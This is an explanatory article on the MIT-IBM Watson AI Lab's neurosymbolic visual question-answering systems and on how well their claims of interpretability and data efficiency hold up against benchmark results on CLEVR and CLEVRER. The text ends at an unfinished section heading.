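# The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's neurosymbolic AI and its claim to interpretability

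## The lab and its case for neurosymbolic AI

The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab was a joint laboratory of IBM and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It started in 2017 and was renamed in 2026. From about 2018, its researchers argued for neurosymbolic AI systems, which combine neural networks that learn from data with explicit symbols and rules that a program manipulates. They expected these systems to need less training data than neural networks alone and to be more interpretable, meaning that a person could better understand why a system gave an answer.

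IBM and MIT announced the lab on 7 September 2017. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *IBM and MIT to pursue joint research in artificial intelligence*, IBM planned to invest $240 million over ten years. In the announcement, the partners named four research areas: algorithms, hardware, applications in industries such as health care and cybersecurity, and the economic and social benefits of AI. They did not mention symbolic AI. The closest they came was a hope for algorithms that could "learn from limited data" when big data was not available.

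Neurosymbolic work became prominent under David Cox, a computational neuroscientist whom IBM hired from Harvard in February 2018 to direct its side of the lab. About a year later, in Xconomy's *A Glimpse of A.I.’s Future?*, Cox named "neural-symbolic" AI as one of the most promising areas and called it "a glimmer of what the roadmap might be for the future". Cox became the work's public advocate, while the research came from a group around Joshua Tenenbaum, a professor in MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences. The group included Chuang Gan, a researcher at the lab, and Jiajun Wu, then a PhD student at MIT.

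### Networks, symbols and coloured blocks

Symbolic AI is the older of the two traditions that the group wanted to join, and it dominated the field from the 1950s through the 1980s. A programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer applies logic to them. Digital Trends' *Neuro-symbolic A.I. is the future of artificial intelligence. Here’s how it works* gives the example of SIR, which Bertram Raphael built in 1964. Given that John is a boy, that a boy is a person, that a person has two hands and that a hand has five fingers, SIR could work out that John has ten fingers. Anyone can check the steps. Symbolic AI has more difficulty when the facts have to come from a photograph. A rule that identifies cats by their pointed ears and whiskers can fail if the cat is in silhouette or half hidden behind a sofa. As Cox put it in TechTalks' *What happens when you combine neural networks and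 rule-based AI?* (2019), "getting the symbols from the real world is much harder than we anticipated".

Neural networks are good at this. A network consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers forward, from the pixels of an image to a label such as "cat" or "dog". Training uses labelled examples to adjust the strengths of the connections between units so that the network makes fewer mistakes. What the network has learned is stored in millions or billions of these connection strengths, none of which has a name. Knowable Magazine explains that this is why people can hardly work out how such a network reached its answer.

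In the lab's hybrid systems, neural networks turn the raw input into symbols, and a symbolic program does the reasoning. The group tested this approach mostly on visual question answering, which means answering a question in words about an image or a video. It usually used CLEVR, a collection of 100,000 computer-generated images of spheres, cubes and cylinders that Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University and colleagues made for this task. The shapes are plain, so most of the difficulty lies in the questions. Some are short ("Are there fewer cubes than red things?"). To answer others, the reader must first follow a chain of references from a brown block to a rubber cylinder to a cyan block.

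Cox worked through a small case in a 2020 lecture at MIT, and the slides, Cox, in *Neurosymbolic AI*, show each stage. The image contains two objects, and the question is "What's the shape of the red object?" A neural network looks at the image and fills in a table:

| Object | Colour | Shape | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | cube | metal |
| 2 | red | sphere | rubber |

Another neural network translates the question into a program, a sequence of symbolic operations. Here the program is Filter(Red) followed by Query(Shape). A hand-written component, the executor, then runs the program on the table. Filter(Red) keeps object 2 and drops object 1. Query(Shape) looks up the shape of the remaining object and returns the answer, "sphere". The execution trace records each operation and its intermediate result.

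Harder questions yield longer programs of the same kind. For "Are there an equal number of large things and metal spheres?" the slides give this one:

```
equal_number(
  count(filter_size(Scene, Large)),
  count(filter_material(filter_shape(Scene, Sphere), Metal)))
```

In the example image the first count comes to three and so does the second, so the system answers yes.

The system on these slides is NS-VQA, which Wu, Gan, Tenenbaum and others presented in 2018. Its designers fixed in advance both the properties (colour, shape) and their possible values (red, sphere). Its successor, the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner of 2019, could learn new values. "Concept" here means a named property or relation, such as "red" or "left of", that a neural component learns to recognise.

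### The public case, 2018 to 2020

Press coverage at the time tended to merge separate claims that the hybrids were more accurate, learned from less data, handled unfamiliar cases and could provide explanations for their answers. Different people made these claims, with different degrees of confidence.

Accuracy was the least of it. Cox's slides credit NS-VQA with 99.8% on CLEVR, against 92.6% for people, and add "Effectively perfect!" But they also list FiLM and MAC at 97.6% and 98.9%, and both of those are end-to-end networks, meaning neural networks trained to go from input to answer without a hand-written reasoning program. So it was simply wrong to write, as Digital Trends did in January 2020, that the question about large things and metal spheres was "next to impossible" for the best neural networks of the day. (The 99.8% figure also wandered. TechTalks attached it to the Concept Learner.)

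The stronger claim concerned data efficiency, or how much accuracy a system reaches from a given amount of training data. Cox told TechTalks that neural networks need "alarming amounts of data", carefully annotated, and that with a symbolic skeleton "you can get by with dramatically less data". Cox limited this claim to compositional problems, which are built from parts that recombine, but headlines dropped that condition. In CLEVR, for example, a handful of colours, shapes and relations generates an enormous number of possible questions. An end-to-end network has to learn the rules of combination from examples, while a hybrid starts with those rules in a hand-written executor and only has to learn the parts. In the lecture, Cox said that NS-VQA reached high accuracy with 1% of the data other methods required. Knowable Magazine gave about 10% for a later hybrid. The lab's web page, *Neuro-Symbolic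 AI*, has only the unqualified statement that these systems "require less training data". That text is at least as old as 5 June 2019, when Brain Networks Laboratory's *[MIT+IBM] Neurosymbolic AI* (2019) quoted it.

The lab's case also included transfer, the ability to use old knowledge in a new situation. In Robohub's *Teaching machines to reason about what they see* (2019), a repost of an MIT News story, Wu said it is very hard for machines to recognise something they have never seen before, and gave a pink elephant as an example. The story's reporter added that a child can describe a pink elephant without ever having seen one. According to Cox's slides, the problem is that concepts (colours, shapes) and reasoning (counting, comparing) are "entangled" in an end-to-end network, so nobody can take the concept "red" out of a question-answering network and use it to search for images. Separating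 concepts from reasoning makes the pieces reusable.

Claims about how far the reuse would extend varied. Jiayuan Mao, the lead author of the Concept Learner paper, claimed that a machine which learns by connecting words with images "is better able to transfer its knowledge to new scenarios", and those scenarios were CLEVR scenes with more objects and harder questions. On its web page, the lab promised easier transfer "across domains", a much broader claim. Cox went further still in the interview with Digital Trends, citing a photograph of a traffic light on fire, collected at a self-driving-car company that Cox had co-founded. A human driver can reason that a burning light no longer signals stop or go and that other drivers will be confused. Cox argued that deep learning was not yet good enough for such safety-critical cases and that "we need additional solutions". This was an argument for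 machines that reason, but Cox did not report a hybrid that had handled a burning traffic light.

The most emphatic claim was that people could read the system's steps. Cox told TechTalks that with the program, "you get to step through it and see what it did". If the answer is wrong, Cox said, the user can see where the system went astray, and if it is right, "you can verify if it did so for the right reasons". In Knowable Magazine, Cox described "symbolic choke points", where everything the system knows has to pass through symbols that people understand. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Concept Learner, made a narrower claim about debugging in the same article, saying that when a mistake occurs, "you can check which module didn't work properly". That could be true even if Cox were wrong that users can verify the system's reasons. Kohli was also more cautious about the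 future, worrying that the approach might not scale because "the symbolic part is still minimal".

IBM's executives and workshop organisers were less cautious. Sriram Raghavan, a vice president of IBM Research AI, said that "you can't build trustworthy explainable systems" with only one of the two traditions (SiliconANGLE, *Could neuro-symbolic AI become a household phrase in 2020?*, 2020). By January 2022, IBM (2022) listed "full explainability by construction" among the problems on which it had progress to present at a workshop.

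Cox's lecture included evidence for readability in a comparison of programs from NS-VQA and from IEP, a 2017 system that also generates programs but executes them with neural modules. One question was "What number of cylinders are gray objects or tiny brown matte objects?" NS-VQA produced nine operations that follow the wording almost phrase by phrase, and answered 1. IEP produced more than thirty, including filters for large, cyan and metal things, none of which appear in the question, and answered 2. On another question both systems answered "no", although IEP's program was again hard to follow, with more than thirty operations.

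### The interpretability argument

Cox and the others made the case for readable steps in interviews and on slides, and left its logic implicit. Written out, it goes like this:

1. The program produces the answer. The executor runs the listed operations on the objects found in the scene, and the result of the last operation is what the system outputs.
2. The symbols in the program mean what their names say. Filter(Red) keeps the red objects, and Query(Shape) returns a shape.
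3. Therefore a person who reads the program and its execution trace sees the reasons for the answer, and can locate the step at which a wrong answer went wrong.

If the system had wrongly answered "cube" in the two-object scene, the trace could help locate the fault. It might show that Filter(Red) returned object 1, the green one, which would mean the system had misidentified the colour. Or it might show that the program began with Filter(Green), which would mean the system had mistranslated the question. An end-to-end network would give only the word "cube". This is the sense in which Cox said that users could "understand and audit what came out".

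### How large the ambition was

IBM presented neurosymbolic AI as a path to general AI, though mostly on behalf of a wider programme than the lab's. On its topic page, *Neuro-symbolic AI*, IBM Research described the approach as "a pathway to achieve artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and said it wanted a revolution in AI rather than an evolution. The page lists publications from 2025, so IBM was still making this claim years after 2019. On another IBM page, also titled *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, the company said its research initiative aimed to close the gap between current systems and "the full goals of AI, including AGI". IBM listed learning with "dramatically less data" and decisions that would be "inherently understandable and controllable" among the initiative's goals. The initiative covered language, mathematics and financial trading, and by 2022 its core was a technique called logical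 neural networks, which is distinct from the lab's question-answering systems.

Cox was more restrained in the 2020 lecture. The slides divide AI into narrow, broad and general, put general AI at "2050 and beyond", and present the research as a path to a "Broad AI" toolbox, with systems that handle many tasks and can explain themselves. On its web page, the lab takes an intermediate position and hopes for "a new era of AI" in which machines learn more as people do.

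### What became of the agenda

Neurosymbolic AI was never the lab's only focus. MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Annual Report 2021–2022* (2022) describes a portfolio of more than 80 projects, which also covered chip design, climate and supply chains. The boom in generative AI came a year later. In MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Annual Report 2022–2023* (2023), the directors said the lab had "pivoted" to give more prominence to generative AI and to foundation models, large networks that developers train once on broad data and adapt to many uses. Neurosymbolic reasoning remained a listed research area, and one project was using neurosymbolic algorithms to simulate cyberattackers. Cox had by then become IBM's vice president for AI models.

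Around 2020, Cox, who now heads IBM's language-model research, had reservations about the technology behind this boom. In TechTarget's *Neuro-symbolic AI emerges as powerful new approach*, Cox argued that transformers, the type of network underlying language models such as GPT, discover statistical regularities. However impressive they were as a step toward understanding language, Cox said, "they are not sufficient".

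On 29 April 2026 the lab became the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab and added quantum computing to its remit, according to MIT Schwarzman College of Computing and IBM's *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI* (2026). Cox and Aude Oliva of MIT stayed on as co-directors. The announcement mentions small and modular language models but not neurosymbolic AI. Jacob Andreas, one of the two people now leading the lab's AI work, praised the Concept Learner in 2019 as a strong argument for going back to abstract programs, when he was an outsider about to join MIT.

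In *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*, an IBM Research interview from shortly after the renaming, Cox said that the early lab had been "planting seeds" across a range of technologies, including generative AI, and that "now it's clear which bets paid off". Cox did not say which bets had failed, and the interview does not mention neurosymbolic AI.

Cox did discuss Mellea, an IBM project for building software on top of language models. He complained that a program written as a natural-language prompt loses the virtues of ordinary software, such as consistency and formal guarantees, and cannot even be moved reliably from one model to another. With Mellea, a developer writes ordinary code that calls functions. A function might prompt the model or switch on an adapter (a small trained add-on), and then parse the result automatically. One such function checks whether an answer is a hallucination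 before the program sends it to the user. Cox wanted to combine the reliability of software with what language models can do. This clearly resembles the older idea of pairing a neural network with a program, but Cox did not connect the two, and he said the user of a Mellea function "doesn't need to know how that function worked".

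## The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner: how it works and what it showed

NS-VQA, the system on Cox's slides, learned to fill in its table of objects from images labeled with the correct table. Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019) tried to do without such labels by training the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner on images paired with questions and answers. Given the answer "cube" to a question about the shape of the red object, the system had to learn both what cubes and red things look like and how to turn the question into a program.

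### Objects and concepts

The system first runs Mask R-CNN, a standard neural network for object detection, which draws a box around each object. Another network, ResNet-34, converts the contents of each box into a vector, a list of numbers describing the object's appearance. ResNet-34 also processes the whole image, because a close crop of a cube gives little idea of its size or position.

Where NS-VQA would now fill in its table, the Concept Learner keeps the vectors and compares them with its concepts. Each attribute, such as shape or colour, has a small network of its own, an "operator". The shape operator maps an object's vector to a new vector in a shape space, where all cubes should point in roughly the same direction whatever their colour. The concept Cube is itself a vector in this space, and training adjusts it along with the operators. The probability that object $i$ is a cube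 is

$$\Pr[\text{object } i \text{ is a cube}] = \sigma\left(\frac{\langle u^{\text{shape}}(o_i),\, v^{\text{Cube}}\rangle - \gamma}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $o_i$ is the object's vector, $u^{\text{shape}}$ is the shape operator and $v^{\text{Cube}}$ is the concept's vector. The angle brackets stand for cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The constant $\gamma$ sets how similar the vectors must be before the probability passes one half, $\tau$ sets how sharply it rises, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. For a relation such as "left of", the system joins the vectors of two objects and compares the pair with the concept Left in the same way.

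### From question to program

Take the question "What shape is the object left of the green cube?" Hand-written rules first pick out the concept words and mark their types: "shape" is an attribute, "left" is a relation, and "green cube" describes an object. A recurrent neural network, the parser, then reads the sentence and builds a program from the outermost operation inwards, choosing from a menu of 13 operations:

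```
Query(Shape, Relate(Left, Filter(Green Cube, Scene)))
```

The parser receives the type of each concept word, not the word itself, so it can handle a question about a colour that did not appear in its training data.

### Running the program on uncertain objects

In Cox's two-object example, Filter(Red) kept one object and dropped the other. This all-or-nothing selection is no use for training, because a slight improvement in how the model represents "red" usually doesn't change the output. The Concept Learner's executor therefore uses soft masks, which hold the probability that each object belongs to the current set. Filter takes the lower of an object's mask value and its score for the concept. Count adds up the mask values, and Exist takes the largest.

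Suppose the scene contains a red sphere, a green cylinder and a green cube. With made-up but plausible numbers, the program runs like this:

| Step | Red sphere | Green cylinder | Green cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter(Green Cube) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Cast to a single object | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 |
| Relate(Left) | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Cast to a single object | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0 |

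The cylinder is green but scores low on Cube, and Filter keeps the lower score. Relate needs one object to start from, so the executor casts the mask to a single object. It converts each probability $p$ into odds, $p/(1-p)$, and divides each by the sum of the odds. The odds are about 0.02, 0.05 and 19, so nearly all the weight goes to the cube.

Relate then looks up each object's probability of being left of the cube, which is 0.96 for the sphere and 0.08 for the cylinder. It actually averages over all possible starting objects, but the other two have almost no weight. After another cast, Query reads the shape of the remaining object. If the first object scores 0.94 for Sphere and 0.03 for each of the other shapes, the system answers "sphere" with a probability of about 0.94.

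### Training

Because the executor only does arithmetic on probabilities, gradient descent can work backwards through it from the error in the answer, slightly adjusting the concept vectors, the operators and ResNet-34 to make the right answer more probable. But the right answer doesn't show which part of the model caused the error. If the correct answer above had been "cylinder", training could lower the probability that the first object is a sphere, or raise the probability that the cylinder is left of the cube.

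The parser needs a different method, since there is no gradient through a choice between Filter and Relate. Mao and colleagues used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The parser samples a program $P$, the executor runs it, and the reward $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The update follows

$$\mathbb{E}_P\left[\, r \cdot \nabla \log \Pr(P)\,\right]$$

which makes programs that produced right answers more probable. At a later stage, with the vision networks fixed, Mao and colleagues also enumerated every valid program for a question and trained on the ones that gave the right answer, some of which did so only by luck.

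Vision and parsing depend on each other. The parser gets few useful rewards while the system cannot recognise a cube, and the system cannot learn what a cube is from badly translated questions. Training therefore followed a curriculum, which began with questions about single objects in scenes of three, went on to simple relations, and ended with the full range of CLEVR questions in scenes of up to ten objects. The vision side stayed near random guessing even on the easiest questions without the gradual increase in objects, and joint training did not converge without the gradual increase in question complexity.

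### Results on CLEVR

Mao and colleagues trained the system on 5,000 images, less than 10% of CLEVR's 70,000 training images. It reached 98.9% accuracy without any program labels. They compared it with MAC, the end-to-end network on Cox's slides, and with TbD, a 2018 system that learns a separate neural module for each operation. TbD's parser was trained on 700,000 labelled programs.

| System | Accuracy, all training images | Accuracy, 10% of images |
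|---|---|---|
| Concept Learner | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| MAC | 98.9% | 67.3% |
| TbD | 99.1% | 54.2% |

With all the data, then, the three are practically level, and the case for the Concept Learner rests on the last column.

It also did well on larger scenes and longer questions. After training on scenes with fewer than six objects and on short questions, it scored 98.8% on scenes and questions of any size, against 91.9% for TbD. The vision side and the executor account for this result, because both systems' parsers had already trained on the full dataset, including the long questions. To test the system on a new colour, Mao and colleagues withheld every image containing a purple object, then fine-tuned it on 100 images that had one. It answered 93.9% of questions about such images correctly, 6.1 points more than TbD, again with a parser that had trained on all of CLEVR.

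Two further results help test the second premise of the interpretability argument, that the concepts match their names. The system classified the colour, shape, size and material of CLEVR objects with about 99% accuracy, though it did less well on spatial relations. It also matched images with captions such as "There is a box right of a cylinder" with 97.0% accuracy, reusing its concepts without retraining the vision networks. The concepts therefore transferred to a new task, but the captions all followed one template and described the same sort of scene.

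### How much the designers built in

Mao and colleagues describe the system as learning concepts, words and parsing "without explicit supervision on any of them". In a narrow sense this is right, since nobody told the system which objects were red or which program belonged to which question. But they supplied a good deal else:

- a detector that had trained on 4,000 additional CLEVR-style images, with a box marked around every object
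- an operation language designed for CLEVR, whose questions also come from programs
- a hand-written executor, so that the system never had to learn how to count, compare or combine sets
- a list of the concept words and their types
- a new type of question ("What's the number of objects that are left of the cube?"), because CLEVR's own questions taught relations poorly

In the 10% comparison, MAC had to learn operations such as counting from examples, and Mao and colleagues themselves give this as the reason for the Concept Learner's advantage. The gap between 98.9% and 67.3% therefore mostly reflects the benefit of having the rules built in, and is poor evidence that one system learns more than the other from the same information.

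The detector explains little of the gap. When Mao and colleagues gave MAC the outlines of the objects to guide its attention, its accuracy with 10% of the images rose only from 67.3% to 68.4%. Program labels alone do not explain the gap either, since TbD had them and its accuracy still fell to 54.2%. The ready-made executor is therefore the most likely main cause, and the curriculum probably contributed.

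The size of the gap also depends on what counts as data. The Concept Learner's 5,000 images came with 20 questions each, half of them easy ones for the early lessons. That makes 100,000 questions, more than a tenth of CLEVR's 700,000 training questions. Including the detector's images, the system used 9,000 images, or about 13% of the training set rather than 10%.

MAC did considerably better in the paper that introduced it, *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018), which reported 85.5% accuracy with a random tenth of the questions. CLEVR has ten questions per image, so that sample would cover about 45,000 different images, compared with 7,000 in a tenth of the images. MAC's lower accuracy with a tenth of the images therefore seems to result more from having few images than from having few questions.

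The saving in training data is still real. If thirteen operations cover a problem, writing them down takes less work than collecting 60,000 more images, but it is unclear how many problems need so few operations.

### NS-VQA and the limits of a language made for CLEVR

NS-VQA had even more supervision. In *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained its vision networks on 4,000 images labelled with every object's colour, material, shape, size and position. They first trained its parser on 270 questions paired with correct programs, three for each of CLEVR's 90 question templates, and then continued with REINFORCE. This produced the 99.8% accuracy on Cox's slides. With 90 labelled programs, accuracy was 74.4%. Cox's remark that NS-VQA needed 1% of the usual data probably refers to a run with 9,000 questions, about 1.3% of the total, which also reached 99.8%. However, every question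 in that run came with its program.

One reviewer of the NS-VQA paper, in comments published by the NeurIPS conference (2018), asked "What are the flaws/shortcomings of this approach?" and what would work on harder benchmarks. The paper's own results already showed some of the flaws. In one test, Yi and colleagues trained NS-VQA on scenes where cubes were always grey, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders always red, green, purple or cyan, then tested it with the colours swapped. Accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.9%, below the 78.8% of the end-to-end network FiLM, because the vision network had learned to tell shapes by colour. A version that judged shape from a greyscale image scored 98.4%, which confirms this explanation.

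This is awkward for the interpretability argument, because the program would have looked sensible, reading Filter(Cube) even while the network was partly filtering by colour. The Concept Learner made the same mistake when Mao and colleagues trained it directly on the restricted scenes. They avoided this by using pre-trained attribute operators and keeping them fixed, which brought accuracy on the swapped colours to 98.9%.

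NS-VQA also had difficulty with questions written by people, who do not keep to CLEVR's templates. In *CLOSURE*, Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) give the example of asking whether all the balls are small. On a set of human-written questions about CLEVR images, NS-VQA reached at most 67.8% accuracy, while Hudson and Manning reported 81.5% for MAC after fine-tuning. Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues also argue more generally that NS-VQA gets its accuracy by "relying heavily on the prior knowledge about the task", and that moving it to other conditions could take much more adaptation and data than a generic network would need.

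Bahdanau and colleagues also tested whether systems trained on CLEVR could answer questions that combined familiar phrases in new ways. One type of question asked about an object that was both left of one thing and the same size as another. NS-VQA answered 33.3% of these correctly, against 63.7% for MAC. But NS-VQA stayed above 95% on four of the seven question types, and after training on 36 examples of each type, with programs, it reached 100% on all seven. MAC, retrained on the same number of examples, still fell short on most. The symbolic part of NS-VQA therefore worked once it had the right program, but the parser, which is a neural network, failed to generalise.

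### Photographs

Photographs contain thousands of concepts, most of them rare, while CLEVR has only 19 in balanced proportions. Mao and colleagues tested the Concept Learner on VQS, a collection of questions about ordinary photographs with 18 candidate answers for each. They extracted the programs with an existing grammatical parser instead of training one. The Concept Learner scored 44.3%, compared with 46.2% for MAC and 43.9% for a simple network that ranks the candidate answers. The paper fairly calls this "competitive", but the Concept Learner no longer had the lead it held on CLEVR.

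An outside group found a larger shortfall. In *Calibrating Concepts and Operations*, Li, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2021) re-implemented the Concept Learner for GQA, a set of multi-step questions about real images. It scored 47.0%, even though they supplied the correct program for every question. Part of the problem was how the executor combined steps. When asked whether there was a bag that was not black, the system answered yes, although the only bag was black, because its high score for "bag" outweighed its lower score for "not black". Doubling the weight of the colour step corrected the answer.

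Li and colleagues then let the system learn how much weight to give each operation and each concept, and accuracy rose to 56.1%. Systems without a symbolic executor reached 60% to 63%. When Li and colleagues replaced the vision network's output with a correct description of each scene, their system scored 89.6%, about as well as people. Most of the remaining error therefore came from recognising things in photographs, the step that Cox had called much harder than anticipated.

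The repair makes the program harder to read. Every step counts equally in the original design, but in the recalibrated one, a reader who sees Filter(Not Black) also has to know how much weight the system gave it.

### The 2025 restatement

Six years later, three of the original researchers returned to the idea in *Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu, 2025). They define a concept as a combination of parameters, a small program and neural networks. "Orange" takes one object and filters by a learned vector, while "left of" takes two objects. An action such as "put left of" also has a precondition (the robot is holding the object), a result (the object is now to the left) and a learned controller that moves the arm. They review systems of this kind for video, 3D scenes, human motion and robotic manipulation. In one, a robot reuses visual concepts learned from images and only has to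 learn how to move things.

They also repeat the old CLEVR result, but say that with 10% of the data the Concept Learner beat all baselines "by 14%". In the 2019 table, the lead is about 30 points. Using Hudson and Manning's own figure for MAC gives a lead much closer to 14.

Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu acknowledge that many such systems still rely on a predefined operation language and set of concepts. Replacing the operation language with ordinary Python would allow loops and recursion, but would make it hard to pass gradients back through the program. People still design the curriculum, and researchers have built the systems for images, video and robots separately, with little shared between them.

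One remedy they discuss is to have a large language model write the programs and name the concepts. *What's Left?* (2023) describes such a system, in which a language model translates the request into first-order logic, a general language of objects, properties and "for all" statements. The same executor runs the result in every domain, but neural networks specific to each domain still have to supply the scores for properties such as "sphere" or "left".

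*Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) uses general-purpose vision-language models for this recognition work too, without any fine-tuning, but still relies on a designed program language. The task is to find the rule that distinguishes one group of images from another. The models did better with programs than alone, with the biggest gains on a dataset derived from CLEVR.

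The emphasis has also shifted. Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu give four advantages for their approach: data efficiency, generalisation to new combinations, continual learning and transfer. They mention interpretability, which Cox had made central to the public case, near the end, among the advantages they "have not fully discussed".

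## CLEVRER: a test of causal reasoning about videos, and how rival systems scored

CLEVR's questions are about still images, so they cannot test whether a system understands what made something happen. *CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan et al., 2019) extended the idea to video. It contains 20,000 simulated five-second videos of cubes, spheres and cylinders moving across a tabletop and colliding, and 305,280 questions about them. Its designers included Gan, Wu, Tenenbaum and Kohli, who also co-wrote the Concept Learner paper. Over the next six years, neurosymbolic systems and end-to-end networks alternately held the top score.

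### Four kinds of question

A physics engine simulates seven seconds of motion, but the video shows only the first five. The other two supply the answers to questions about what happens next. Templates generate all the questions, which fall into four types (the examples are shortened):

| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 219,918 | How many spheres are moving when the video ends? |
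| Explanatory | 33,811 | Which of these is not responsible for the two spheres' collision? *Option: the green cube's entrance* |
| Predictive | 14,298 | What will happen next? *Option: the metal sphere and the cylinder collide* |
| Counterfactual | 37,253 | What will happen without the rubber sphere? *Option: the cube collides with the metal sphere* |

Descriptive questions have one-word answers. Predictive questions have two options, and explanatory and counterfactual questions have up to four. More than one option can be right. Per-question accuracy counts a question as correct only if the system judges every option correctly. A system that is right about each option 90% of the time would get only about 66% of four-option questions right, if its errors were independent. Random guessing scores about 8% on explanatory questions, 25% on predictive ones and 10% on counterfactual ones.

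In CLEVRER, one event is "responsible" for another if it came just before it in the history of the same object, or if a chain of such events links the two. A slight bump therefore counts as a cause even if the later collision would have happened anyway. So the explanatory questions test whether a system can trace a chain of events. Only the predictive and counterfactual questions were meant to go beyond what the video shows.

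### NS-DR: a program with a physics predictor

Yi, Gan and colleagues first tested existing systems. The end-to-end network MAC, adapted to video, correctly answered 85.6% of descriptive questions but only 13.7% of counterfactual ones, and it did worse than guessing on predictive questions. A version called MAC (V+), which also received every object's outline, colour, material and shape, did better but still got only 25.1% of counterfactual questions right. The researchers concluded that a system needs both to represent objects and to model how they move.

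Their own system, Neuro-Symbolic Dynamic Reasoning (NS-DR), adds a physics predictor to the design of NS-VQA. For the counterfactual example above, it works like this:

1. The video parser, a Mask R-CNN, finds the objects in each frame and labels their colour, material and shape.
2. The physics predictor, a neural network called PropNet, represents objects as points in a graph and pairs of objects as links. From the last few frames it predicts where each object will be next and which pairs will collide, then continues from its own predictions. To simulate the scene without the rubber sphere, the system deletes that point and its links.
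3. The question parser uses one network to translate the question into a program and another to translate the option.
4. The executor, a set of hand-written Python functions, checks whether the event in the option is among the predicted events.

In simplified form, the combined program is:

```
Belong_to(
  Collision(Cube, Metal Sphere),
  Get_counterfact(Rubber Sphere))
```

The program is easy to read, but nearly all the difficulty is in `Get_counterfact`, which returns whatever events the neural network predicted. If the network predicts a slightly wrong path for the cube, the trace will be missing a collision and won't show why. A person who knows the right answer could still tell which module had failed, as Kohli promised. But Cox claimed more than this, that users can verify the system's reasons.

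Yi, Gan and colleagues called NS-DR an "oracle model". They did not define the term, but later work by the same group uses it for systems that train on simulator labels, which are unavailable for ordinary videos. NS-DR's video parser trained on 4,000 frames with every object outlined and described. Its question parser trained on 1,000 programs for questions and 4,000 for multiple-choice options. The researchers acknowledged that such data is "hard to acquire in real-world applications".

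### How the early systems compared

Two rivals soon followed. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Grounding Physical Concepts of Objects and Events Through Dynamic Visual Reasoning*, introduced the Dynamic Concept Learner (DCL), another system from the lab and its collaborators. At DeepMind, Ding, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning*, presented an end-to-end network called Aloe. Per-question accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

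| System | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual | Training labels besides answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC (V+) | 86.4 | 22.3 | 42.9 | 25.1 | object outlines and properties |
| NS-DR | 88.1 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 42.2 | object outlines and properties, collisions, programs |
| DCL | 90.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 46.5 | object locations, programs |
| Aloe | 94.0 | 96.0 | 87.5 | 75.6 | none |

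DCL applies the Concept Learner's method to moving objects, learning concepts such as "moving" and "collision" from questions and answers. It recognised colours, shapes and materials with over 99% accuracy, collisions with 96.9% and movement with 89.7%. This is good evidence that its concepts matched their names, at least on CLEVRER. When Chen and colleagues added the simulator's labels, counterfactual accuracy rose only from 46.5% to 46.9%, so missing labels were not the main obstacle. Chen and colleagues pointed to the difficulty of predicting motion far ahead.

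### Aloe and the case against hand-written modules

Aloe starts with MONet, a network that learns without labels to divide a picture into objects. MONet turns each of 25 frames into eight vectors, roughly one per object. A transformer then processes these vectors together with the words of the question. Its basic operation is self-attention, which updates each vector with a weighted mixture of the others. This lets the network combine information about a cube in one frame with information about the same cube later, or with the word "cube". A small final network turns the result into an answer. Aloe has no program, question parser or separate physics model.

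Ding, Hill and colleagues also hid some of the object vectors during training and had Aloe predict them from the rest. This could teach the network how objects move, even from videos without questions.

They then removed or replaced one part at a time and measured counterfactual accuracy, which was 75.6% for the full system:

- 68.7% without the prediction of hidden objects
- 55.1% when attention across time could only link whole frames, not individual objects
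- 32.4% with a grid of image features instead of objects
- 9.9% with ordinary network layers instead of self-attention

The scores of DeepMind's Aloe show that CLEVRER does not require a symbolic executor. A network may still need objects, since Aloe's score fell by 43 points when they were replaced. Yi, Gan and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about objects from MAC (V+).

Ding, Hill and colleagues also argued that symbolic modules are brittle. They gave the example of CATER, a test of finding an object that may be hidden under a cone. Using NS-DR there would require replacing its rules about collisions and removed objects with rules about hiding places and grid positions, then changing the vision network's output to match. Aloe's architecture worked on CATER without changes. It also worked on ACRE, a test of which objects make a machine light up, where it scored 91.8% on new combinations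 of features, against 69.0% for a neurosymbolic system.

This is a fair criticism of NS-DR, whose operations include some, such as `Filter_collision`, that few other tasks would need. But Aloe had to be trained from scratch for each test, so only its architecture carried over. Some parts of hybrid systems are also less specialised. DCL learned a new concept, "falling", from 393 real videos of block towers and their questions, then correctly answered 92.6% of questions about other towers, compared with 87.7% for MAC.

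Aloe also weakened the claim that hybrids need less data, because it matched the earlier best systems with about 40% less training data. The reduction was only in questions and answers, since Aloe still learned to predict hidden objects from all the videos. With half the questions, it scored 37% on counterfactuals with this extra training and 13% without it. NS-DR was efficient with a different kind of data. Its question parser needed only 1,000 programs to reach full accuracy, but somebody has to supply those programs.

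Ding, Hill and colleagues conceded that neurosymbolic models "are often easier to interpret" and that Aloe's attention weights are harder to make sense of than explicit symbolic steps.

### Counterfactual questions that need no counterfactual

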